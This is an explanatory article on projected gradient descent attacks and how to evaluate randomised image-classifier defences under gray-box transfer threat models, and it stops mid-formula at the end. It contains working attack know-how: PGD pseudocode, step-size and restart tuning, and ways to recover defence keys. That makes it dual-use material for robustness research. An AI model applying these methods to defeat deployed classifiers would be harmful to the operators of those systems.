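# Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks in gray-box transfer tests of randomised defences

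## Adversarial examples and defences that use randomness

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it choose the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Some defences make the classifier's predictions depend on chance or on a secret random choice, so an attacker can't be sure what will process the image. A gray-box transfer test measures how much this protects against an attacker who knows only part of the defended system. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a model they can inspect, then submits them to the defended system. The usual method for computing them is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps while keeping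 the total change to the image within a set limit.

### Loss, gradient and perturbation budget

An image is represented by a list of numbers x, its correct class is y, and θ stands for the network's parameters, the weights learned in training. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x holds 3,072 numbers. The network turns x into a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly this output fits the correct class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

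Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). Each entry of this gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if one number in the image rose slightly. Moving each number a little in the direction that raises the loss lowers the probability of the correct class, until another class becomes more probable.

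Let f(x) be the predicted class. An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is an image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, add that the altered image must still truly belong to class y, so a cat repainted as a dog does not count. Testers keep ε small so that they can assume the class is unchanged without inspecting every image. Searching for δ is then an optimisation problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as maximising L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ.

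The norm determines which changes count as small. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change a red value of 120 to anything between 112 and 128, and change every other value in the image by up to the same amount. Under an L2 budget, a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 norm of about 1.74. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change every value in that image by only 2.3 steps out of 255, or a single value by half its range.

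Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, depends on the attack's norm and budget ε, so results can't be compared unless both are given. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 76.10% at L∞ ε = 8/255 and 82.11% at L2 ε = 0.5 for the same randomised CIFAR-10 model, each after 100 steps of PGD.

A linear model shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative raises the score by ε·m·n, or about 96m for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal magnitude they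 would typically shift the score by less than 2m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, ε times the sign of each gradient entry. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images at ε = 0.25.

### Transfer between models

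An attacker who cannot compute gradients on the defended model (the target model) can use gradients from a different model (the source model) to make an adversarial example. The example transfers if it succeeds against the target model.

Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and training small networks on each. They distorted test images until a network trained on the first half misclassified all of them, then gave the same images to the other networks. A network with the same design, trained on the second half, misclassified only 5.9% of them, against 2.4% for images with random noise of about the same strength. When they increased the average distortion from 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that strength. For a network trained on the first half but with different layer sizes, the error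 rose from 26.2% to 98%. A change that only just fools the source model is therefore a poor test of the target model, because it can fail where a slightly larger change in the same direction would succeed.

On the linear account, independently trained networks share errors because the effect of a change to the input depends on its direction, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. A direction that causes errors in one network therefore tends to cause them in another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial examples made using a deep network to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A third model, built to respond less linearly, chose the same wrong class as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explained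 every shared mistake.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) later proposed an explanation based on the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they suggested that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They perturbed training images so that a standard network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. Every new label looked wrong to a person. A network trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. They also trained five network designs on a set made this way using a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the designs that learned more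 from this set. Five designs is a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves a lower bound on the probability that a small perturbation changes a classifier's prediction, for images that a generator produces from random numbers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction s of these images, the lower bound for a single small perturbation that changes both predictions is only 2s smaller. The theorem shows that shared perturbations exist under this data model, but not that an attack on one classifier will find them.

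Two versions of one randomised defence usually share their training data, and often nearly all their weights, so one would expect adversarial examples to transfer better between them than between two unrelated networks. The amount of transfer has to be measured. In a benchmark on ImageNet-type photographs, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of these images that each model misclassified. I-FGSM is the repeated form of FGSM, close to plain PGD, and GRA is another gradient-based attack from the same benchmark.

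| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 26.2 | 8.7 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |

VGG-16 and ViT are undefended networks of other designs, and the last two columns show defences that add random noise. The two attacks perform almost equally well on the source model but very differently on all the others. If Wang and colleagues had run only I-FGSM, both DiffPure and ViT would have looked nearly immune, even though ViT is undefended.

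### Where the randomness enters

A draw is one sampled value of a defence's random choices. A defence can introduce randomness at several points between the image and the answer. *Faults That Fortify*, a 2026 paper on hardware-induced randomness, distinguishes randomness in inputs, intermediate features and parameters. Defences that randomly choose among whole models or alter the output need separate categories.

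Most defences in this literature randomise the input. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 331 pixels, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Sharad and colleagues add a small random number to every pixel value, then remove fine detail, for example by smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with its own Gaussian noise, and returns the majority vote. DiffPure adds noise to the image once, then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classification.

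Other defences randomise the network rather than the image. Noise injection perturbs the values that one layer passes to the next. A random mask switches off a random subset of units or weights, as in Monte Carlo dropout. Weight noise adds small random numbers to the trained weights. Switched precision rounds the network's numbers to a randomly chosen number of bits, and stochastic quantisation makes the rounding itself random.

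A defender can also train a pool of complete models and pick one at random for each image. The protection depends on how much the models differ, because random selection doesn't help against an adversarial example that fools all of them.

The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) applies randomness at the output, for a narrower purpose. It randomly rescales the network's raw class scores to mislead attackers who build adversarial examples by querying the model and watching its scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest, so scaling of this kind cannot stop an adversarial example built on another model and will show no benefit in a transfer test.

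### Fresh randomness and fixed secrets

The timing of a system's random choice matters to a tester at least as much as its location. Fresh randomness means a new draw for each prediction. For example, the noise defence of Sharad and colleagues generates a new random key for every image and derives all the pixel noise from it. A fixed secret is a random choice that the defender makes once and then hides, such as a key, a mask or a training seed.

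When a defence draws fresh randomness for each attempt, the same altered image may fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. Sharad and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples no longer form a fixed set. Each image has a probability of fooling the classifier, which the tester has to estimate by submitting the image many times. Sharad and colleagues averaged over 200 runs in their experiments.

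When the secret is fixed, the deployed classifier is deterministic, so repeating a test on the same image gives the same result. The result can still depend on which secret the defender chose, and a result from a single copy of the system may be luck. The tester therefore needs several copies with independently chosen secrets, and has to craft the adversarial examples without using the secret of the copy under attack. A fixed secret also helps the attacker, because every answer from the system gives information about the same function.

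How to test a randomised defence depends on whether the randomness occurs in training, prediction or both. The method in *Faults That Fortify* runs a graphics processor at reduced voltage during training, so that hardware faults randomise the learning, but leaves prediction deterministic. Repeating predictions would not measure that randomness, so the tester would have to train the network several times. If a defence uses a pool of secretly trained models and chooses a new one for each image, the tester needs to repeat both training and prediction.

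### Why designers expected randomness to help

When a defence draws new random values for each image, the attacker cannot know in advance which version of the model will classify it. Xie and colleagues built their defence on this reasoning. They considered it computationally impossible to craft one change that defeats all 12,528 patterns, and they expected attacks with many steps to overfit to one network so closely that a slight resize would undo them. Sharad and colleagues argued that the attacker must find a perturbation that works for most random draws, which is harder than finding one that works for a single known classifier.

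Early results seemed to support this. Xie and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that their networks classified correctly and attacked Inception-v3 without using any knowledge of the defence. DeepFool, an iterative attack, cut the bare network's accuracy to 0%, but the network with random resizing and padding still classified 98.3% of the same images correctly. This contrast makes the defence look stronger than it is, because DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. Its images therefore sit just past that boundary, and almost any disturbance can push them back. FGSM is a cruder attack, but it changes the image by the full amount allowed, and it cut the defended network's accuracy to 52.4% at the largest of three limits.

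An attacker who cannot predict a randomised defence's next draw may still know how the defence produces its draws, and can look for a change to the input that works on average over many of them. When Sharad and colleagues gave attackers this knowledge along with the network's weights, the attacks defeated all three randomised defences in their study, though they needed more steps or larger changes as randomness increased. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness and can even make a defence weaker.

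## Deciding what the attacker knows

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide what the attacker knows, because this can determine whether a defence looks strong or useless. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested several image transformations, including random cropping and rescaling, against an attacker who had the trained networks but not the transformations in use at test time. The paper called this test gray-box in one sentence and white-box in the next. The better defences still classified up to 50% of the adversarial images correctly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the same transformations with full knowledge of how they worked. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget the first paper had used.

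### What authors mean by gray-box

Sharad and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who has the complete network, including its weights, but does not know about the defence. They run standard attacks such as FGSM and DeepFool on the undefended network, then submit the results to the same network with a randomised defence in front of it. *DAFAR* (2021), which describes a defence that plugs into an existing network, uses the same definition. *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021) nearly reverses it, giving the attacker the training images but not the structure of the network. It also uses the term for an attacker who knows the architecture but lacks the weights.

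In papers about fixed secrets, the attacker usually knows the defence but not the particular values it uses. In *Random Mask*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) permanently delete a random set of neurons from a network before training. Their gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights or the mask. To simulate this attacker, they gave the source and target models either the same structure with different initial weights, or the same proportion of deleted neurons in different random patterns.

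Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, replace some of a network's internal values with noise during training, so each trained copy is different. Their attacker knows the architecture, training algorithm, defence and distribution of the training data, but not the trained parameters. They call this a "translucent-box" attack. Other researchers had called it black-box, but Ge and colleagues objected that the attacker knows enough to build another such network. They also wanted to distinguish attackers who train copies of the target from attackers who send it many queries.

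Hu, Nalisnick and Welling (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption*, scramble the image with a secret key, denoise it with a trained network, unscramble it and then classify it. Everything except the key can be public. They divide gray-box attacks into light, medium and dark, by whether the attacker has all, some or none of the trained weights, and note that Mądry and colleagues call the dark case black-box.

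*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) cleans images with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It picks one of several at random when the system runs. The attacker always has the protected classifier and its weights. If the attacker lacks the defence's parameters, Meng calls the attack black-box, although Sharad and colleagues would call it gray-box. Meng's gray-box attacker knows the defence but cannot predict which autoencoder will run.

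| Authors | Their label | Network weights | Type of defence | Hidden part of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharad and colleagues | gray-box | hidden from nobody | hidden | all of it |
| Luo and colleagues | gray-box | hidden | known | the mask |
| Ge and colleagues | translucent-box | hidden | known | its trained parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | light gray-box | known | known | the key |
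| Meng | gray-box | known | known | which autoencoder runs |
| Athalye and colleagues | white-box | known | known | the draw for each prediction |

The bottom two rows describe almost the same attacker. Suppose a defence randomly picks one of several autoencoders for each image. The attacker has copies of them all, runs PGD against random picks, and submits the result, which the defence processes with a newly picked autoencoder. Athalye and colleagues would call this white-box, because the attacker knows the distribution of the random choice, just not its outcome. Sharad and colleagues also class attacks that average over sampled draws as white-box. In Meng's terms, however, the attack is gray-box, because the attacker cannot predict the pick.

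*Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives three definitions of gray-box attacks before choosing one. Instead of defining such terms again, Athalye and colleagues listed the parts of a system that a defender might hide. Their approach is safer for a tester. The tester can then use "white-box" for an attacker who lacks only fresh randomness, and "gray-box" for one who also lacks some lasting part of the system, such as its weights or a key, as long as the test report lists every missing part.

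### The attack as a game

Sharad and colleagues describe an attack as a cryptography-style game between an attacker and a classifier. The attacker interacts with the classifier through two "oracles", services that accept requests without showing how they handle them. In the targeted version of the game, the attacker wants the classifier to choose a particular wrong class.

1. The attacker receives the perturbation budget ε, a set of labelled images, the number N of images to attack, and a description of the classifier. All differences in knowledge enter through this description. It contains the weights and the whole defence for a white-box attacker, and only public information for a black-box attacker.
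2. The attacker may send any image to the Classify oracle, which runs the defended classifier and returns the predicted class. If the defence uses fresh randomness, each request gets a new draw.
3. When ready, the attacker sends the Attack oracle an original image x, an altered image x′ and the desired class.
4. The Attack oracle refuses the request if the attacker has already submitted an altered version of x. Otherwise it runs the classifier once on x′ and adds a point if the prediction is the desired class and x′ lies within ε of x.
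5. After N attempts the game ends. The attacker's success rate is the number of points divided by N.

The rule of one scored attempt per image stops the attacker from earning extra points by changing a few pixels of an example that already works. If the classifier is randomised, the rule also stops the attacker from resubmitting an image until a favourable draw comes up. Because each image gets only one draw, the success rate varies from one run of the game to the next.

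Classify requests do not count as attempts, and the game sets no limit on them. This helps the attacker a great deal when the defence uses a fixed secret, because an image that fools the classifier through Classify will fool it again through Attack. If the defence uses fresh randomness for each request, the attacker only learns from repeated requests how often an image succeeds. A white-box attacker gains nothing from Classify because they can already run their own copy of the classifier. Many transfer tests leave out Classify, which makes the attacker weaker than the game allows, and the tester should report this.

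The untargeted version needs a small change before it is used on randomised defences. Sharad and colleagues count a success when the prediction for x′ differs from the prediction for x. If predictions vary by chance, the classifier can give two different answers for an unaltered image, and this would count as a success even though the attacker did nothing. Comparing the prediction for x′ with the correct class y, on images that the defended classifier reliably gets right, avoids most of these false successes.

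Under the game's definition, a defence protects against a given attack if the attack's success rate falls far below its value on the undefended classifier, or if the attacker needs a much larger ε to reach the same rate. A tester therefore has to run the attack on the undefended classifier too.

### Planning the test

The list by Athalye and colleagues covers the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness at test time, and whether the attacker can query the system. For a randomised defence, it helps to divide the defence into its type, its parameters, and its random draw or key, because published tests differ in which of these the attacker knows. An attacker who lacks an item must use a substitute, and the strength of the test depends on how good that substitute is.

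| Item | What the attacker substitutes if it is missing | When a tester can reasonably withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Source models of several common designs | Seldom; as an extra test of a private system |
| Weights | A network that the attacker trains with the same procedure and a different random seed | The model runs on a secure server and its owner has not released the weights |
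| Training data | Similar images, or images labelled by the target's own answers | The data are private; not for a public set such as CIFAR-10 |
| Type of defence | The undefended network, or a range of likely defences | Only for a baseline |
| Parameters of the defence, such as noise strength or the weights of a denoiser | Published settings, a range of guesses, or a denoiser that the attacker trains | The owner set or trained them privately |
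| Draw or key | For fresh randomness, samples from the same distribution; for a fixed secret, other keys from the same generator | Fresh draws: whenever the random numbers are unpredictable. Fixed secrets: if the owner can replace them and queries do not expose them |
| Query access | Extra source models, held back to check each example before submission | The attacker cannot see the system's answers |

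*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of attacks with limited knowledge, identifies two options for the attacker: build a source model or learn from the target's outputs. Some recent attacks do both. The attacker in the table's last row has neither the target's weights nor its outputs and must rely entirely on transfer, so a poor source model will make the defence look good.

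A missing item may have several plausible substitutes, and the tester should try them all. Hu and colleagues compute gradients in four ways: through the classifier alone, through the classifier and a denoiser trained on unscrambled images, through a denoiser trained with the attacker's own key, and through a keyed denoiser with a new random key at each PGD step. For each attack they report the lowest of the four accuracies, reasoning that a knowledgeable attacker would use the most harmful gradient. An attacker could identify this gradient by training a second copy of the system with a different key and trying all four on it.

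Hiding both the weights and the key from the attacker makes the result hard to interpret, because high robust accuracy could come from hiding either one. Even an undefended network trained from a different seed may resist some of the examples. The tester can separate the two effects by hiding only the key, then hiding both. The light and dark cases of Hu and colleagues allow this comparison.

Athalye and colleagues argue against limiting the attacker's computing power. In their view, a defence is no more robust because an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one, and a limit of a few thousand attack steps is artificial. Sharad and colleagues see more value in increasing the computation an attack needs. They suggest that randomised defences may be safe, even against a white-box attacker, in applications where the attacker has to produce the example in real time. A time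 limit in a test reflects a real attacker only if the application imposes it, and not if it was chosen to keep the experiment short. Someone who alters a stored photograph before uploading it, for example, can take as long as they like.

### Which secrets a defender may keep

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to image classifiers and concludes that a tester cannot reasonably assume the defence algorithm is secret, even if the attacker has no access to the model's weights. Athalye and colleagues similarly hold that the attacker should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the system.

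This rules out using Sharad and colleagues' gray-box attacker to test security. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to one "an absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in earlier work, but only to show that some defences failed even against it, and they discourage others from citing that work to justify the practice.

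*DAFAR* argues for assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defence. Confidentiality and product packaging make it hard for an outsider to learn everything about commercial software, and an owner can add or remove a plug-in defence without touching the classifier. This fairly describes a company that downloads a public network and puts a private defence in front of it. The attacker can get the weights from the same public source but may not know what the company added. But packaging only delays the discovery. Staff leave, people take products apart, and submitting the same image several times can reveal a defence with fresh randomness, because the answers differ. The owner can replace a leaked key by generating another, but has to design a new defence once the algorithm is known.

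Carlini and colleagues accept small secrets if the defender can replace them efficiently and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract information about them. Fresh randomness is acceptable as long as the attacker knows its distribution, since the system replaces the secret at every prediction. Its source must be sound enough that the attacker cannot predict the draws. Carlini and colleagues give a fixed random vector added to the network's output as an example of a bad secret, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

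Fixed secrets in published defences meet these conditions less well than the word "key" suggests. Hu and colleagues argue that a short key is easier to keep private than the weights of a large network. This is true of storage, but replacing the key requires training a new denoiser, because they train the denoiser on images scrambled with that particular key. Changing the mask in the defence of Luo and colleagues requires training the whole network again.

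An attacker might also extract the key. Hu and colleagues keep the unscrambling step out of the denoiser because an attacker might otherwise recover the key by sending in simple patterns, such as an image with a single bright column, and watching where the pixels went. They count about 47 million possible keys for a 32 × 32 image, which makes an accidental match unlikely, but a computer can search that many if it can recognise the right key. An attacker who holds the denoiser's weights may be able to recognise it, since the denoiser should work best on images scrambled with the key used in its training.

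Where the key is stored also matters. Hu and colleagues motivate their defence with self-driving cars, which must classify images on board, so anyone with the car has access to the model. The car needs the key for every prediction, so someone who can read the weights from its memory could probably read the key as well, unless the manufacturer protects the key in separate hardware. The assumption that the attacker knows the weights but not the key is easier to justify when the scrambling happens on a server and the network is a public download.

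The comparison with cryptography has a deeper weakness, because an adversarial example made with the wrong autoencoder, mask or key may still work on the right one, whereas decrypting a message with the wrong key normally yields nothing useful. Meng had MagNet select autoencoders at random by analogy with a cipher, whose security rests on the number and diversity of its keys. In MagNet's tests, accuracy against one strong attack rose from 0% when the attacker knew the autoencoder to 80% when the choice was random. But a defence could have billions of keys and gain almost nothing from them if the resulting classifiers all make the same mistakes, so counting keys cannot replace a transfer test between independently keyed copies.

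Ge and colleagues argue that a defence that works only when the trained weights are secret is worth having as an intermediate goal, until someone achieves the ultimate aim of resisting white-box attacks. Their assumption suits academic work because a published paper normally gives the architecture, training process, defence and dataset, which is everything an attacker needs to train a copy. Carlini and colleagues caution that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the other way round.

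## Running the PGD attack

The attacker uses the source model to maximise the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) over perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, while keeping each pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1. A deep network's loss is too irregular to maximise exactly, so PGD increases the loss in small steps and computes a new gradient after each one.

### Deriving the step

Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear. If z is the current image, g is the gradient there and s is a small step, then

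L(θ, z + s, y) ≈ L(θ, z, y) + Σ gᵢsᵢ.

The best step makes Σ gᵢsᵢ as large as possible, and its shape depends on the norm.

Under L∞, each value can move by up to α independently of the others. The sum Σ gᵢsᵢ is largest when every value moves by the full α, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative, so s = α · sign(g). Under L2, α limits the length of the whole step, so moving one value further leaves less room to move the others. The best step moves each value in proportion to gᵢ, which gives s = α · g/‖g‖₂.

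Both formulas ignore the overall size of the gradient, so α directly sets the length of the step. Mądry and colleagues preferred sign steps because they make α easier to choose. A gradient entry of exactly zero has no sign, so a sign step leaves its pixel value unchanged.

After a few steps the image may lie outside the budget, and PGD then projects it back. For L∞, it clips each value to within ε of the original and then to the valid range. At ε = 8/255, a red value of 250 can fall to 242 but can't rise above 255. For L2, it multiplies the whole perturbation δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever its norm exceeds ε, then clips the image to the valid range. This clip can't enlarge any change, because the original values were already valid, so the image stays within ε.

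```
input: image x, correct class y, source model θ,
       budget ε, step size α, steps T, starts R

best ← x;  best_loss ← L(θ, x, y)
repeat R times:
    z ← project(x + random perturbation within ε)
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, z, y) with respect to z
        z ← project(z + α · direction(g))
        if L(θ, z, y) > best_loss:
            best ← z;  best_loss ← L(θ, z, y)
return best
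```

| | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| direction(g) | sign(g) | g/‖g‖₂ |
| project(z) | clip each zᵢ to [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε], then to [0, 1] | if ‖z − x‖₂ > ε, replace z with x + ε(z − x)/‖z − x‖₂; then clip to [0, 1] |

The word "descent" is used because optimisation problems are usually written as minimisation, and gradient descent steps against the gradient. Maximising L is the same as minimising −L, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss. The update still adds the gradient step and increases the loss.

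The pseudocode returns the image with the highest loss rather than the first one the source model misclassifies, because images that barely cross its decision boundary transfer poorly.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.4. It predicts class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.4) belongs to class A and scores 0.3. The attacker has an L∞ budget of ε = 0.10, takes steps of α = 0.04 and starts from the original input.

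With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for class A is log(1 + e^(−score)), which rises as the score falls. At the starting point, the gradient of the loss is about (−1.28, 0.85), with signs (−, +), so each step lowers x₁ by 0.04 and raises x₂ by 0.04.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Score | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.3 | 0.55 | A |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44) | (0.46, 0.44) | 0.1 | 0.64 | A |
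| 2 | (0.42, 0.48) | (0.42, 0.48) | −0.1 | 0.74 | B |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.52) | (0.40, 0.50) | −0.2 | 0.80 | B |

The third step would move both values 0.12 from the original, so the projection clips them to 0.10. Further steps change nothing, because the image is already at the corner of the allowed square where the score is lowest. There the score has fallen by ε(3 + 2) = 0.5, from 0.3 to −0.2. A budget below 0.06 could not change the prediction from class A, because the score would fall by less than 0.3. A tester who stopped after one step would have recorded a correct prediction and missed the adversarial example found at the second step.

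With an L2 budget of 0.10 and the same step size, each full step moves along (−3, 2)/√13 and lowers the score by about 0.144. The score goes from 0.3 to 0.156, 0.012 and −0.061. The last drop is smaller because rescaling shortens the third step. The attack still succeeds, but only narrowly, because the L2 ball doesn't reach the corners of the square.

Here a single step of size ε would have given the same L∞ perturbation as PGD, because the gradient of a linear score has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network the signs vary with the input, so the attacker has to recompute them after each step.

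### History: from FGSM to PGD

FGSM (2014) is the attack in the pseudocode with one step, α = ε and no random start. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier like the one above. At ε = 0.25, it raised a logistic regression model's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the FGSM step and clipped the image after each one. They called this the basic iterative method (BIM), also known as I-FGSM. They changed each pixel value by 1 out of 255 per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, with ε in the same units. This gives 10 steps at ε = 8, enough to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of an Inception-v3 network at the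 smallest budgets, but then gained little until ε passed 32. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every ε below 48. Kurakin and colleagues explained that FGSM adds noise of size ε to the whole image, while repeated steps find finer changes.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used the same update from random starting points inside the budget, and the name PGD now usually refers to this version. To test whether the starting point matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the budget would be. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much higher losses than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks could exist.

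Later tests support the conjecture for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, but not in general. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on published defences. It lowered the published robust accuracy of that network only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but in 13 of 49 tests on deterministic models it lowered the published figure by more than 10 percentage points. Most defence papers had relied on PGD or weaker attacks, and Croce and Hein attributed PGD's failures to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss.

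### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The step size α multiplied by the number of steps T should be at least 2ε, because a random start can put a pixel value at one edge of the budget when the best value is at the opposite edge, 2ε away. If the steps are very large, though, the image jumps from edge to edge without settling. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, used a step size of 0.15ε for most experiments, with 20 steps for white-box attacks and 10 for transfer attacks.

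The best PGD settings vary between models. Croce and Hein ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each for 100 steps with five restarts. A step size of ε/4 with momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next, was most often the strongest, but not for every classifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also warns that the best step size and number of steps differ between defences. It notes that BIM, PGD and similar attacks tend to give similar results. Tuning one of them is therefore a better use of time than running them all.

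More steps strengthen the attack until the loss levels off. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. For an adversarially trained network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, and advise more steps when the step is smaller or the budget larger. However, a high step count doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually plateaus after a few iterations.

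Random restarts can find adversarial examples that extra steps miss. An outside evaluator attacked the same pre-trained network with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, and accuracy fell by 4.3 points to 52.9%. The evaluator used 1,000 test images, so a sampling error of a point or two either way is likely, but that is too small to explain the whole drop. Restarts can matter even when the final losses are similar, because a slightly higher loss may be enough for an image to cross the decision boundary.

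Adding PGD steps and restarts on the source model lowers accuracy less in a transfer test than in a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with 40 steps from one start and then with 100 steps from 20 starts. Accuracy on the attacked network fell from 93.2% to 89.3%. When they made the examples on an independently trained copy instead, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.7%. The heavier attack is still worth running because it removes one explanation for a high score, that the attack used too few steps or restarts, but it is unlikely to make up for a poor source model.

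Restarts can also inflate the measured success rate when the defence draws fresh randomness. Testers commonly count an attack as successful if any restart fools the model, but *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that a random classifier will eventually misclassify even an unaltered image if it is submitted often enough. If a defence misclassifies a clean image 2% of the time, twenty submissions would produce at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. In a transfer test, the attacker can avoid this problem by choosing the best restart on the source model and submitting only that image to the target.

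Computing time limits all three settings. IBM's guide to its HEART testing library, *Projected Gradient Descent*, records a run over 10,000 images on a small classifier that took about nine hours on an ordinary processor and 28 minutes on a graphics card. Restarts multiply these times. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that giving every image the same number of steps is wasteful, and that an attacker with limited time should give low priority to the most resistant images. This makes sense when computing time is fixed, but an attacker without a deadline can work on the hard images as well.

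### Cross-entropy and margin losses

The choice of loss can matter more than any of these settings. Let zᵢ be the network's raw score for class i, and pᵢ the probability that it computes from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ.

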